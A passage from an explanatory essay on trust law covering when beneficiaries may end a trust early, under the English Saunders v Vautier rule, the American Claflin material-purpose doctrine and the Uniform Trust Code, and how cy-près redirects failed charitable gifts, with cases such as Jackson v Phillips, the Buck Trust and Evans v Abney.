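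The trustee and the fund's manager both had a right to substantial fees from the fund. The trustee might therefore use the property to benefit people other than the investors, so the investors did not satisfy the rule in *Saunders v Vautier*. Most professional trustees charge fees, so applying this reasoning very strictly would leave few trusts that beneficiaries could end under the rule. In practice, beneficiaries can usually deal with this by paying the trustee what the trust owes before they take the rest.

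### Is the property already theirs?

The usual defence of the rule is that the property already belongs to the beneficiaries. Paul Matthews, a trusts scholar and judge, argues that owning something means being the person who decides what happens to it. Someone who gives property away cannot also keep the right to tell the new owner how to use it.

Lord Langdale gave a more practical reason in a case decided a year after *Saunders v Vautier*. At 21, Daniel could have sold his right to the stock to a buyer willing to wait four years, but he would have received less than the stock was worth because of the wait. Enforcing the delay would therefore not have kept the money safe for him, and might only have made him poorer.

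The argument from ownership does not explain all the cases. Wilde points out that the landowners in *Re Bowes* had a right to have trees planted but no right to the £5,000, and that the beneficiaries of a discretionary trust own nothing until the trustees choose them. He thinks the rule creates ownership in these cases, although ownership was supposed to justify the rule. Lord Herschell seems to have had doubts too. In *Wharton v Masterman*, he said that judges had at first assumed the rule more than decided it, but that it was now too well established to question.

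A more serious objection is that many settlors delay a gift to protect someone. Wilde imagines an orphan of 18 who is due to receive a fortune at 25 but wants it now to give to a religious cult. He argues that a judge should be able to refuse in such an extreme case. Judges already sometimes refuse to hand over one beneficiary's share if this would harm the others. In *Lloyds Bank v Duker* (1987), for example, a judge ordered trustees to sell a block of company shares and divide the money, instead of giving one beneficiary a majority of the shares. But no English court has refused in order to protect the person asking, and *Re Johnston* suggests a court would not.

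One reply is that an 18-year-old can give away wages or lottery winnings without asking a judge. The law treats people of that age as adults, and an exception for inherited money would be odd. Critics can answer that a gift, unlike wages, comes on the giver's terms.

Another reply is that settlors can protect the beneficiary by wording the gift differently. Wright could have left the stock to someone else if Daniel died before 25, or let the trustees decide how much to give him. The Manitoba Law Reform Commission thought this made the rule worse. A settlor with a good lawyer could avoid it, while someone who wrote "at 25" in a homemade will might not know it existed.

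The commission also found that judges tended to read a will in whichever way produced a fair result. In *Fast v Van Vliet* (1965), a woman had left her grandson a share of her estate, to be paid when he turned 25. He asked for it early. One judge noted that the grandson had been "rather shiftless" and that his father thought him incapable of running a business. Two of the three judges held that the gift was contingent on his reaching 25, so he had to wait. The third thought he was his grandmother's favourite and the money was already his.

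Alberta changed its law in 1973 so that beneficiaries need a court's approval to end or vary a trust, even if they are all adults and all agree. The judge must be satisfied that the arrangement appears to be "of a justifiable character". In 1975 the Manitoba commission recommended a similar law that would also require the court to consider what the settlor wanted, and the province later began requiring court approval. American courts also generally reject the English rule, to protect the settlor's material purposes.

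Requiring court approval gives some protection to people like Wilde's orphan, but it burdens every other family. In Alberta, Anne, Ben and Clara would have to go to court to divide their £1 million even though none of them objected, and the judge might refuse.

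## The Claflin doctrine and the material-purpose test

American courts often refuse to end a private trust if ending it would defeat a material purpose, meaning an important aim of the settlor's, even when all the beneficiaries are adults and agree to end it. The rule comes from *Claflin v. Claflin*, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided in 1889. American courts had generally followed the English cases until then (Wiedenbeck 1985, *Missouri's Repeal of the Claflin Doctrine*), but a large majority of states later adopted the new rule.

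### A son who asked for his inheritance early

In July 1885 Wilbur Claflin made a will that divided the residue of his personal estate equally among his wife, Mary, and his sons, Clarence and Adelbert. Ten days later he changed it. Mary and Clarence would still receive their thirds outright, but the trustees would pay Adelbert $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. The statement of facts in OpenJurist's *149 Mass*, a volume of Massachusetts case reports, gives no reason for the change, but Claflin had evidently thought about Adelbert in particular.

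Adelbert was under 21 when his father died. He had turned 21 and received his first $10,000, but was not yet 25, when he went to court in November 1888 to ask for the rest. Some later summaries give his age at the time of the suit as 18, which contradicts the judgment. He argued that the money was entirely his and that the trustees were causing him needless inconvenience and expense by holding on to it. His mother and brother agreed that nobody else had any claim to it.

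The court agreed too. Justice Field wrote that Adelbert's interest was "vested and absolute", as Daniel Vautier's had been in England. The English judges had ignored the delay in Vautier's case because they thought it was inconsistent with owning the property, but Field saw no inconsistency. An earlier Massachusetts case had held that people may leave their property on any conditions they like, unless a condition breaks a rule of law or offends public policy. Field thought making Adelbert wait until he was 25 or 30 did neither.

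Massachusetts courts had ended some trusts early, but Field distinguished those cases from Claflin. In some, the trustee had no duties left or had accomplished the trust's purpose. In others, nobody could give a good reason to continue the trust, sometimes because one person had come to own the whole fund in a way the settlor had apparently not expected. In Claflin, Field wrote, "nothing has happened which the testator did not anticipate".

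The will had no spendthrift clause, so Adelbert could sell his interest and his creditors could take it. The delay therefore seemed to have little point. Field answered that a settlor can insist on the restrictions he imposed even if he could have imposed more. The delay also had some use, because Adelbert was less likely to spend the money while the trustees held it.

An English court would have given Adelbert everything. He was an adult, nobody suggested that he was of unsound mind, and no one else could ever be entitled to the money, which is all that *Saunders v Vautier* requires. A Massachusetts court would presumably have made Daniel Vautier wait until he was 25. Wiedenbeck quotes the trusts scholar Austin Scott's summary that in the United States the settlor can dispose of the property as he likes, while in England the beneficiary can dispose of his interest as he likes.

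### Who has to agree

Section 411 of the Uniform Trust Code now contains the rule. By 2022, 36 states and other jurisdictions had enacted some version of the Code, according to the ACTEC Foundation's *The Uniform Trust Code Turns 25*, an interview with David English, the law professor who led the drafting. English said the Code gave this part of the law a "liberalizing nudge". Section 411 covers private trusts that the settlor cannot revoke, and its requirements depend on who wants to end the trust.

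A living settlor and all the beneficiaries can together end a trust even if it still serves a material purpose. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws reasons that nobody with a possible interest in continuing the trust is left to object. The settlor must consent to ending the trust, but the beneficiaries alone decide how to divide the property.

States that have enacted the section, *Modification or termination of noncharitable irrevocable trust by consent*, disagree about whether a judge should review an agreement to change or end a trust. The Missouri Revised Statutes (2011) allow most of these trusts to end by consent without court approval. The Maine Legislature requires a judge to find that ending the trust is in the beneficiaries' best interests.

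If the settlor is dead or refuses to agree, the beneficiaries need a court to end the trust. They must all consent, and the judge must conclude that the trust does not have to continue "to achieve any material purpose". This test is easier to meet than the one in section 410(a), under which a trust ends by itself once no purpose remains. Under section 411, a judge can end a trust that still has a purpose, as long as that purpose is not significant. The trustee can argue against ending the trust but cannot veto it.

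The Code also allows a court to end a trust over a beneficiary's objection. Suppose Anne and Ben want to end the £1 million trust from the previous section, but Clara, now an adult, does not. An English judge cannot overrule her, but an American judge applying the Code can if the trust could have ended with her consent and the court adequately protects her interest. The judge might keep her share in trust, or order the others to buy her an annuity or pay her what her interest is worth. This procedure does not let Anne and Ben override the settlor's material purposes, which would have prevented them from ending the trust even if Clara had agreed.

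A representative can sometimes consent for children, people who lack capacity and people not yet born. American law traditionally did not allow this when a family wanted to end a trust. The representative must not have a conflict of interest, which usually rules out another beneficiary, since a larger share for one is likely to mean a smaller share for the other. The court can appoint someone independent instead.

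### Weighing the purpose against the reasons for ending

Under section 411, beneficiaries cannot end a trust that is still needed to achieve a material purpose, however good their reasons are. The American Law Institute took a different view in section 65 of its Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of the law that courts often consult but do not have to follow. According to the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, section 65 lets beneficiaries end a trust that still serves a material purpose if their reasons outweigh that purpose.

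Suppose Adelbert, at 23, had a chance to buy a share in a sound business while the trustees held $40,000 for him. Under the Code, he would probably lose a suit to end the trust early, because his father wanted him to be older before he got the money. Under the Restatement, he could argue that the business was worth more to him than the protection the trust gave him. The judge would then have to decide how much weight to give the father's caution, without guidance from the will.

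The Restatement's approach makes it easier to end a trust that does more harm than good. But it also lets the judge make a decision that the settlor in Claflin had made himself, and a careful settlor may be no better protected than a careless one if the judge finds the beneficiaries' reasons persuasive.

### What makes a purpose material

Every trust has terms that say how long it lasts, so if carrying out those terms counted as a material purpose, beneficiaries could never end a trust early. A federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected that reading in *Rust v. Rust* (1949), which the New Hampshire Bar News discusses in *Probate Litigation* (2011). The judges said such a rule would go too far in "preferring the dead over the living". The material purpose is the settlor's reason for wanting the trust to last, such as a fear that a son will waste the money.

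Wiedenbeck thinks the answer is easy for several kinds of trust. If a settlor delays payment to a sole beneficiary beyond the age of majority, as Claflin did, the settlor plainly wanted to keep the money out of that person's hands until the payment date. If the trustees may choose how much to pay, the settlor wanted them to go on judging what the beneficiaries needed, and ending the trust would prevent that. English law can give the opposite answer here too, since the beneficiaries of a discretionary trust can sometimes end it together.

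A support trust also has a material purpose, because a beneficiary who received the whole fund might lose it and have nothing to live on. But a trust is a support trust only if its wording limits what the beneficiary can receive. In Wiedenbeck's example, a direction to pay B as much of the income as is necessary for his support creates a support trust, while a direction to pay B the income "to be used for his support" only explains the gift. The judges in *Re Osoba* distinguished between a motive and a limit in much the same way when deciding who owned a surplus.

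The hard cases are ordinary family trusts that pay income to one person for life and then give the capital to others. The settlor may only have wanted to share the property between two generations, and dividing it now with everyone's agreement would not defeat that purpose. But the settlor may also have doubted that the older beneficiary could manage money. Most American courts will not assume this just because the trust benefits one person first and others later, so they look for further evidence in the deed or outside it. If Anne's trust had no other protective terms, an American judge could probably let her, Ben and Clara end it, and an English judge would have to.

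The Restatement similarly starts from the position that "[m]aterial purposes are not readily to be inferred." To find one, a court generally needs some sign that the settlor had a particular concern, such as a beneficiary's judgment or maturity, though the design of the trust can itself be enough.

### Is a spendthrift clause enough by itself?

A spendthrift clause stops a beneficiary from selling or pledging their interest and keeps creditors from reaching it. Under the older American rule, such a clause was enough by itself to prevent the beneficiaries from ending the trust. The reasoning was that a settlor who does not trust a beneficiary with the power to sell future payments presumably does not trust that person with the whole fund.

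But spendthrift clauses are "nearly ubiquitous" in trust deeds, as Greenleaf Trust, a Michigan trust company, puts it. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws believed that drafters often added them with little thought, so under section 411(c) courts should not presume that a spendthrift clause is a material purpose. It can still be one if the evidence shows that the particular settlor cared about it.

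Many states did not accept the change. The Kansas committee that adapted the Code struck the word "not" from section 411(c), so that courts would presume a spendthrift clause is a material purpose. Greenleaf Trust counts Michigan among 12 states that adopted nearly all of the Code but left this provision out. The Ad Hoc Massachusetts Uniform Trust Code Committee, whose version became law in 2012, removed it to preserve the state's rule that a spendthrift clause is a material purpose. Vermont enacted the Code's wording. Illinois requires judges to consider the clause as a factor, but the clause does not prevent them from ending the trust.

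A spendthrift clause can also determine the outcome when nobody asks a court to end the trust. The Code lets the people concerned settle many questions about a trust by agreement out of court, as long as the agreement doesn't violate a material purpose. In a 2021 case about a trust created for Clifford Allen McGregor, the Nebraska Supreme Court held such an agreement invalid. Greenleaf Trust reports that the agreement failed merely because the trust contained a spendthrift clause, not because of any change to who received what.

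The Code's drafters have the better argument about evidence, because a clause that appears in nearly every trust is weak evidence of what one particular settlor wanted. But the presumption matters because the settlor is usually dead, and there may be no other evidence. In that case, the beneficiaries in Kansas have to show that the clause was unimportant, while in Vermont their opponents have to produce some evidence that it was important. Courts in the two states could therefore reach different results on identical deeds and the same evidence about the settlor.

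### One purpose achieved, another still running

The Supreme Court of Vermont's *In Re Estate of Brown* (1987) shows how a trust can continue after its main purpose has apparently been achieved. Andrew Brown died in 1977 and left his whole estate in trust. The trustee was to pay for the education, particularly at college, of the children of Brown's nephew, Woolson. Once the trustee decided that their education was complete, he was to spend the income, and as much capital as necessary, on the care of Woolson and his wife, Rosemary, for the rest of their lives, in the style "to which they are accustomed". After both parents died, any surviving children would share what remained.

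The trustee paid for the children's education, decided their education was complete and began paying the income to the parents. In 1983 the parents asked a probate court to end the trust and give them the capital. They argued that the only purpose left was to maintain their way of life, and that they needed the capital for it. Their children consented. The probate court refused, but a higher court agreed with the parents because it thought education had been the trust's only material purpose.

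The trustee appealed, and the Supreme Court of Vermont reversed that decision. He had argued that this was a support trust, but the court disagreed because he had to pay the parents all of the income, not just what they needed. The court also held that it was not a spendthrift trust, because nothing in the deed showed that Brown had wanted to stop the parents from transferring their interests. But it found a second material purpose, which was to give the parents an income for life under the trustee's management, and ending the trust would have put that income at risk.

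The judges inferred that Brown wanted to keep Woolson and Rosemary from managing the money because he instructed the trustee to maintain the couple's accustomed style of living for "the remainder of their natural lives". They would not have inferred this if he had simply left the couple the income for life and the capital to their children. Their reading is reasonable but not obvious, since Brown might have mentioned the couple's style of living only to tell the trustee how much capital to spend.

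Because of the second purpose, the judges did not have to decide whether the education purpose was over. The trustee had said it was, but on appeal he questioned whether all the beneficiaries were before the court, since another child might still be born. The lower court had found that Rosemary could not have more children and that Woolson was unlikely to.

### When something happens that the settlor did not expect

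Claflin's son lost partly because his father had foreseen everything that happened. When circumstances arise that the settlor did not foresee, section 412 of the Uniform Trust Code lets a court change the terms or end the trust, a power called deviation. The change must further the trust's purposes and, as far as practicable, follow what the settlor would probably have wanted.

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws gives the example of a beneficiary who cannot earn a living because of poor health or serious injury. A judge might increase that person's payments. If Adelbert had become too ill to work at 22, he could have argued that his father set the ages of 25 and 30 for a healthy young man and would have wanted to help him sooner. He could not have relied on section 412 merely because he wanted the money, since that is not unexpected.

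Unlike section 411, section 412 does not require the beneficiaries to agree. A single beneficiary or the trustee can apply, and a spendthrift clause is no obstacle. The unexpected fact may have existed when the settlor made the trust, as long as the settlor did not take it into account. When the court ends a trust this way, the property typically goes to the current beneficiaries and those next in line, often in proportion to the value of their interests.

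Courts had long been more willing to change how a trustee managed property than to change who received it. Section 412 allows both kinds of change. It also allows a judge to change management terms that have become impracticable or wasteful, even if the settlor foresaw the problem. The Ad Hoc Massachusetts Uniform Trust Code Committee described the power to alter who receives property as a change in the state's law for private trusts, although Massachusetts courts had started to move in that direction.

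### Ways round the rule, and Missouri's repeal

Wiedenbeck mainly criticizes *Claflin* because it often fails to protect the money. A beneficiary who cannot get the money early can sell the interest instead, as Lord Langdale had pointed out in England. If the trustees held $40,000 for Adelbert, a buyer should in theory have paid close to that amount, because the buyer would eventually receive all the capital and the income it had earned. American courts later held that a buyer must also wait for the date in the deed. Few people in the United States bought interests like this, so Adelbert might have had to accept much less.

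Beneficiaries can also pay the trustee to cooperate. If they agree in writing to an early handover of the property, they generally can't hold the trustee liable for it later. William Fratcher, another scholar Wiedenbeck quotes, complained that *Claflin* therefore let trustees charge whatever they liked for cooperating. He thought the rule's spread might be connected to the growth of trust companies over the same period, since they lose their fees when a trust ends.

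A spendthrift clause prevents a beneficiary from selling his interest, and one commentator proposed limiting the material-purpose rule to trusts that have such a clause. Adelbert would then have received his money, because his father's will had no spendthrift clause. But whether most trusts could be ended early would also have depended on a clause that settlors may never have read.

Missouri went further in 1983, when its legislature let a court end or change a private trust if all the adult beneficiaries with capacity consented and the change would benefit those who could not consent, such as children and people not yet born. The court did not have to find that the settlor's material purposes would still be met. Wiedenbeck called this a repeal of the Claflin doctrine, "at least in part".

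The legislature had based the provision on England's Variation of Trusts Act 1958. The English Act deals only with people who cannot consent, because adults who agree can already end a trust under *Saunders v Vautier*. Missouri had never given its adults that right. Read narrowly, the new law let a family with a baby ask the court to end its trust, but not a family of consenting adults. Wiedenbeck saw no reason for this difference and argued that the law should cover both.

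It was also unclear how much the settlor's wishes still mattered. Wiedenbeck suggested two approaches. A judge could ask whether the settlor would have accepted the change in return for an unforeseen advantage, or could simply decide what was best for the beneficiaries. The first approach would have kept much of *Claflin*, while the second would have replaced the settlor's paternalism with the judge's.

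Missouri enacted its own version of the Uniform Trust Code in 2004 but did not return fully to the old rule. A provision in the Missouri Revised Statutes (2019) still lets a court end some trusts early if all the adult beneficiaries with capacity consent and the court finds that the interests of anyone who has not consented are adequately protected.

### Does the test leave the choice to the judge?

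The New Hampshire Bar News notes that the Uniform Trust Code relies on the phrase "material purpose" without defining it. The Restatement acknowledges that identifying such a purpose is often "a relatively subjective process". If judges can either find or decline to find a material purpose in a few words about someone's style of living, critics can fairly ask whether the settlor's wishes really determine the outcome.

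*Estate of Brown* supports the objection. A lower court found only one material purpose in a short passage and ended the trust, while the Supreme Court of Vermont found a second in the same words and kept it going. In the Bonardi case, a trial judge ended the trust and an appeal court restored it. The best evidence of the settlor's purpose often comes from the lawyer who drafted the deed, or from relatives and friends who heard the settlor explain it. Decades later, these people may have died or forgotten, and the relatives may want the money.

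But a judge has less freedom than the objection suggests. A judge applying section 411 is not supposed to ask whether the beneficiaries would be better off without the trust, though a Missouri judge might have asked that under the 1983 law. The Restatement also leaves more to the judge than section 411 does, because the judge has to find the purpose and then decide how much it matters. And the terms of a trust like Adelbert's make its purpose fairly plain.

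A definition of "material" would probably not help much with the remaining cases. The judges in *Estate of Brown* disagreed more about what the settlor had cared about than about what the word meant. English law avoids that inquiry by letting the beneficiaries decide, but this allows them to defeat even a purpose that the settlor made clear.

The New Hampshire Bar News suggests that settlors write their material purposes into the deed. This should work well if the settlor explains a real concern, for example that a son has a gambling problem and should not control the capital before he is 40. It would work less well if lawyers began declaring every term of every trust to be material, because judges would then have to decide whether the settlor had meant it, as they do with spendthrift clauses.

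## Cy-près: when a charity's purpose is achieved or impossible

When a charitable trust has achieved its purpose, or no longer can, a court usually uses cy-près to redirect the property instead of returning it to the donor's family. The name comes from the Norman French for "as near as possible".

Justice Gray explained the reason for the cy-près power in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867). A charitable trust can last for ever, so unforeseeable events will defeat many donors' plans. If the property went back each time, it would go to increasingly distant relatives of a donor who had deliberately given it to the public instead of to them.

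Gray relied on English cases. In one, Elizabeth I had founded a hospital for forty lepers. By the time the case reached Lord Eldon, leprosy had almost died out in England and the hospital had only three members left. He approved a plan to spend its income on a general infirmary, which would give preference to any lepers who applied.

Lopez (2009), in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux*, quotes American judges who called the doctrine "odious" and "obnoxious". Its bad reputation came partly from cases in which the English Crown, not a court, had picked the new use. In one, money left for reading Jewish law, which was then an illegal purpose, went to a Christian chapel. Gray held that American courts had no such royal power. They had to stay as close as possible to what the donor wanted, and if the trustees could still follow the donor's instructions, a judge could not change them just because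 another use seemed wiser.

A judge has to decide whether the purpose has failed, whether it failed before or after the gift took effect, whether the donor had a wider charitable aim, and which new purpose is close enough to the original.

### Has the purpose failed?

Traditionally, an American court could use cy-près if a charity's purpose had become impossible, impracticable or illegal. Section 413 of the Uniform Trust Code adds wastefulness as a fourth ground, so a purpose now fails if it becomes "unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve, or wasteful". The Vermont General Assembly has enacted the same words in *§ 413. Cy pres*. England has a longer list of grounds in section 62 of the *Charities Act 2011*.

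| Situation | England, section 62 | Uniform Trust Code, section 413 |
|---|---|---|
| The charity has achieved its purpose | Purposes "as far as may be fulfilled" | Not mentioned, but arguably "impossible to achieve" |
| Nobody can carry out the purpose | "cannot be carried out", or not as the donor directed and in the spirit of the gift | "impossible to achieve" or "impracticable" |
| The purpose is now against the law or harmful | No longer charitable in law, for example because it is "useless or harmful to the community" | "unlawful" |
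| The fund is larger than the purpose needs | The purposes use only part of the property | Possibly "wasteful" |
| Someone else now does the work | "adequately provided for by other means" | Possibly "wasteful" |
| The area or group of people is out of date | No longer suitable or practical | Possibly "impracticable" |
| The money could do more good if combined with a similar fund | A ground in itself | Not mentioned |
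| The purpose is now a poor use of the money | No longer "suitable and effective" | Possibly "wasteful" |

For several of the English grounds, including the last, the court must consider both the spirit of the gift and current social and economic conditions.

The main omission from the American list is a purpose that has been achieved. *Restricted Charitable Gifts*, an article by a law professor at the University of Oregon, treats a fund to cure a disease as having an impossible purpose once "the cure has been found". This makes sense, because nobody can find a cure that has already been found. But achieving a purpose does not always count as failure. Suppose a donor's trust pays a charity for ten years and then gives the capital to the donor's children. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws regards the charitable purpose as fulfilled after the ten years, so the children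 receive the capital and cy-près does not apply.

When a charitable fund's purpose has failed, section 61 of the Charities Act requires English trustees to take steps to put the property to effective charitable use.

### Did it fail at the outset or later?

A family has a much better claim if the gift never took effect. In an English case that Gray discussed, a man left money to continue *The Voice of Humanity*, a periodical published by an animal protection society. His widow was to benefit from the money first. When he made his will, no issue had appeared for nearly a year, and by the time his widow died, twenty years later, the society no longer existed either. The judge held that the gift had failed. He added that if the periodical had still existed when the man made his will and had closed afterwards, a court could have used the money for the donor's more general purpose.

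Once property belongs to charity, the family no longer has a claim to it. For Gray, the decisive moment was the donor's death, even if the trustees received the money later. English courts generally require the donor to have had a wider charitable aim only if the purpose failed at the outset. Section 62 broadens what counts as failure but does not change that requirement.

Returning a failed gift is often impractical if thousands of people gave small sums. The Charities Act 2022 replaced the English rules on failed gifts from 31 October 2022. Under the new section 63A, a charity may redirect money from collecting boxes, lotteries and similar events even if the donors cared only about the purpose that failed. It can usually do the same with a single gift of £120 or less, unless the donor said in writing that they would want the money back if the purpose failed. For larger gifts, the charity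 can agree with the Charity Commission, the regulator, on reasonable steps to find the donors, and may redirect the money of anyone it cannot find. The Commission or a court can also decide that donors could not reasonably expect their money back, for instance because they gave it so long ago.

If the charity raised the money through an appeal, a majority of its trustees can now choose the new purpose themselves under section 67A, but they need the Commission's consent if the sum is more than £1,000.

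### Did the donor have a wider charitable aim?

Suppose a woman leaves money to a village school that closes before she dies. If she wanted to educate local children, she would probably have been happy for another school to have it. If she cared only about that school, perhaps because her mother taught there, she might have preferred her family to have the money. Under the traditional doctrine, a court could redirect the money only if it found that she had a general charitable intention.

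Section 413 presumes that the donor had a general charitable intention. The commissioners reasoned that most donors would rather see their money go to another charity, and that courts could usually find such an intention anyway, however vaguely the donor had expressed it. Lopez describes this as a presumption that an opponent can rebut, but the section leaves little room for rebuttal because it provides that the trust "does not fail" and that the property "does not revert".

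Lopez thinks the Code gives too much weight to the public interest, and wants courts to presume that the donor cared only about the stated purpose. He accepts that courts would then refuse cy-près more often, but expects the clearer rule to save money on litigation. The commissioners' presumption seems closer to what most donors would want, since a person who leaves money to charity has already decided not to leave it to family. Kansas rejected section 413 and kept an older statute that still requires the court to find a general charitable intention.

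A donor can include a clause that returns the property to the family if the purpose fails. Under the Code, such a clause overrides cy-près only if the property goes back to a donor who is still alive, or if less than 21 years have passed since the trust began. The Maine Legislature's *Title 18-B, §413. Cy pres* allows 50 years. If someone gave land for a clinic in 2001 and died in 2010, the 21-year limit would let the family recover it if the clinic closed in 2015, but not if it closed in 2026. The commissioners wanted to avoid the trouble that very old clauses cause. For example, a buyer may hesitate to take land that unknown descendants of a long-dead donor might one day claim.

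### Money left to end slavery

*Jackson v. Phillips* shows how a court can redirect money after the donor has apparently got what he wanted. Francis Jackson, a Boston opponent of slavery, died in 1861. He left $10,000 to trustees, including the abolitionists William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips, for books, newspapers, lectures and other ways of creating "a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery", and another $2,000 to help people who had escaped from slavery. He also left $5,000 to Phillips, Lucy Stone and Susan B. Anthony, as trustees, to secure laws giving women the vote and the other civil rights men had. Both groups of trustees could receive more of his estate after his children died.

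Jackson's daughter Harriette Palmer and her family contested the gifts. The court heard the case in 1863 and again in November 1865. While the judges were considering it, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, so they heard further argument in March 1866. The family's lawyers said that Jackson had wanted to free slaves, not to feed or educate them. They argued that because the slaves were free, his purpose was fulfilled and his heirs should have the money.

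Gray held that the gift for women's rights was void because a trust to change the law is not charitable. The third of the residue Jackson had meant for it would go to his heirs. His daughter Eliza Eddy, one of the heirs, later left Stone and Anthony amounts equal to what she had inherited from her father, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Bacon v. Ransom* (1885).

The antislavery gifts survived because Gray held that abolition had not fully accomplished either of their purposes. He described Jackson's immediate purpose as the moral education of the public, which people would need as long as "selfishness, cruelty, the lust of dominion" remained. Jackson's ultimate aim, in Gray's reading, was to improve the lives of Black Americans, and the freed slaves still needed help and schooling.

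In his will, Jackson hoped the women's rights trustees would continue "until the rights of women shall be established equal with those of men". He wanted the antislavery trustees to become a permanent organisation too, but set no such end point for them. Gray also reasoned from this difference that the antislavery trust did not have to end when slavery did.

The court's reading is generous, because Jackson asked for public sentiment that would end slavery, and the family's lawyers interpreted those words more naturally. If a court can restate a campaign's aim as the moral education of the public, no campaign will ever finish. Still, it is hard to see why Jackson would have wanted a permanent organisation if he thought its work would end with slavery.

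Gray looked to two English cases to choose the new purposes. In 1723 Thomas Betton had left half the income of a fund to free British slaves in Turkey and North Africa. Over the next century the trustees found few such slaves, and the money piled up. One judge wanted to spend it on the will's two other causes, church schools in and around London and needy members of a London livery company. Lord Cottenham instead gave it to schools throughout England and Wales, because Betton had not limited this part of his gift to London. In the second case, Lady Mico had left £1,000 in 1670 to free "poor slaves", without saying where. By the 1830s the fund had grown a hundredfold and Parliament had abolished slavery in the British colonies, so the court spent the money on schools for the people just freed there. Gray thought this case was closest to Jackson's.

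The court asked John Codman, an official known as a master, to recommend what to do with each fund. Only $1,049.90 was left of the money for fugitives, and it went to poor Black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery. For the larger fund, four of the seven trustees wanted to split the money between the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a weekly newspaper, and an organisation that ran schools for freed slaves in the South. The other three wanted all of it to go to the schools, and Codman agreed. The newspaper sold no more than three thousand copies, and its original goal had already been achieved.

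The trustees received the money in January 1868 but did not pay it to the schools. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Attorney General v. Garrison* (1869) records that four of them, including Phillips and the donor's brother Edmund, wanted to give the schools at most $5,000 and spend the rest on winning Black Americans the vote. They thought Francis Jackson would have preferred this. The court removed all four. It refused to reopen its earlier decision and said it could not have approved a political purpose anyway. In a letter in the online archive Digital Commonwealth, Edmund wrote that he did not think the court had any right to rule on the legacy.

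These men had known Jackson and may well have been right about what he would have wanted. But cy-près could not help them, because the new purpose has to be charitable even if the donor would have preferred a political one.

### A fund too large for its county

The Buck Trust tested whether a purpose fails when a fund becomes far larger than the donor expected. Beryl Buck died in Marin County, California, in 1975. She left most of her estate, including oil company shares worth about $11.7 million, to care for the needy in Marin and for other charitable purposes "in that county". According to *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987), Shell bought the shares in 1979 for about $253 million, and the fund later grew to about $450 million. Marin had 227,000 residents and was the second-wealthiest county in the United States.

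The San Francisco Foundation, which served Marin and four neighbouring counties, distributed the income. In 1984 it asked a court to let it spend some of the money in the other four. It argued that keeping so much money in such a rich county was "impracticable" and "inefficient", not that Marin had no needs left. John Simon, a Yale professor, supported the foundation, suggesting that Buck might have wanted to share her unexpected wealth with Marin's neighbours.

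The foundation's own director had written in 1983 that worthwhile requests from Marin exceeded the available income. A consultant the foundation hired concluded that no amount of giving was likely to meet all of a community's legitimate needs.

Early in the trial, Judge Homer Thompson excluded evidence about needs in the other counties. The Los Angeles Times' *Legal Battle Intensifies Over Marin Charity Trust* called this a "strategic setback". Dale disagrees. He thinks the foundation knew existing law was against it and needed to win on appeal, where the exclusion would probably have helped. But it still had to show that its spending in Marin was inefficient, so it called witnesses to criticise grants it had previously praised. This angered its own staff and the charities it supported.

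In July 1986, after nearly six months of trial, the foundation withdrew its request and asked to resign as trustee. Some of its allies continued to pursue the request, so Thompson still had to decide the case. In August he refused to apply cy-près, finding that Buck had wanted the money to stay in Marin "irrespective of its value". Nobody appealed. The trust paid more than $12 million in legal fees.

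Buck plainly had a general charitable intention, since her will told the court to choose other charities if her purposes became impossible. The request failed because her purposes remained possible. Marin still had good uses for the money, even if other counties had better ones.

The Code's newer "wasteful" ground might not have changed the result. *Restricted Charitable Gifts* suggests that this ground may cover an endowment that produces far more income than its purpose needs, but Marin's charities could have used more than the trust had to give. An English court might have had more freedom, because it could have asked whether the restriction was still a "suitable and effective" way to use the money in current social and economic conditions. But it would also have had to respect the spirit of the gift, and all five of Buck's wills limited the money to Marin.

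The restriction still allowed money spent in Marin to benefit people elsewhere. In August 1987 Thompson began hearings on 21 proposals for large projects with wider benefits, as the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck’s $438-Million Fund* reported. The new Marin Community Foundation took over the distribution of the money, according to its *Our History*.

### A park that went back to the family

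In *Evans v. Abney* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1970), a charitable purpose had clearly failed, but the state courts still refused to redirect the property. In his 1911 will, U.S. Senator Augustus Bacon left land to the city of Macon, Georgia, as a park for white people only. The city kept the park segregated for years, then began to let Black residents in. Some of the park's managers sued to have the city replaced as trustee. In 1966 the Supreme Court held that nobody could run the park on a segregated basis.

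Black residents and Georgia's attorney general asked the state courts to remove the racial restriction and keep the park open. The courts refused because they thought segregation was essential to Bacon's plan. He had written that the two races should be "forever separate" and that the land should "under no circumstances" have any other use. The courts concluded that he would rather have had no park than an integrated one, and returned the land to his heirs.

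The Supreme Court upheld the decision. Justice Black wrote that the Georgia courts had applied neutral rules about wills, and that losing such trusts was "part of the price we pay" for letting the dead control property.

Justice Douglas, dissenting, replied that returning the land to Bacon's heirs violated Bacon's wishes at least as much as integrating the park. Bacon had forbidden anyone to sell the land and had left his heirs no right to it. Returning it would not keep the races apart either, because heirs who built a restaurant or flats there would have to admit Black customers or tenants. Since segregation was no longer possible either way, Douglas thought a park for everyone came closer to Bacon's plan than no park at all.

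Douglas has the better argument if the court must get as close as possible to the whole gift. The Georgia judges have a stronger case if the court must guess what Bacon would have chosen, because he had made his views on integration clear. Under section 413 a court would not have to guess. The purpose had become unlawful and Bacon was long dead, so the land could not go back to his family, and even a clause in the will requiring its return would have expired.

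### Does cy-près keep charities going for too long?

Critics can object that cy-près lets a charity continue after its work is done. *Jackson v. Phillips* is good evidence for this, since almost any purpose looks unfinished if a judge describes it broadly enough. English trustees can sometimes even choose the new purpose themselves under section 67A.

But a court can keep property in charity without preserving the institution that holds it. Under section 413, it can end the trust and distribute the property to other charities. Jackson's trustees were left with little to do except pass his money to an organisation that already ran schools. The objection is stronger when a court gives the same trustees a new purpose, and in that case a judge could ask whether another charity would use the money better.

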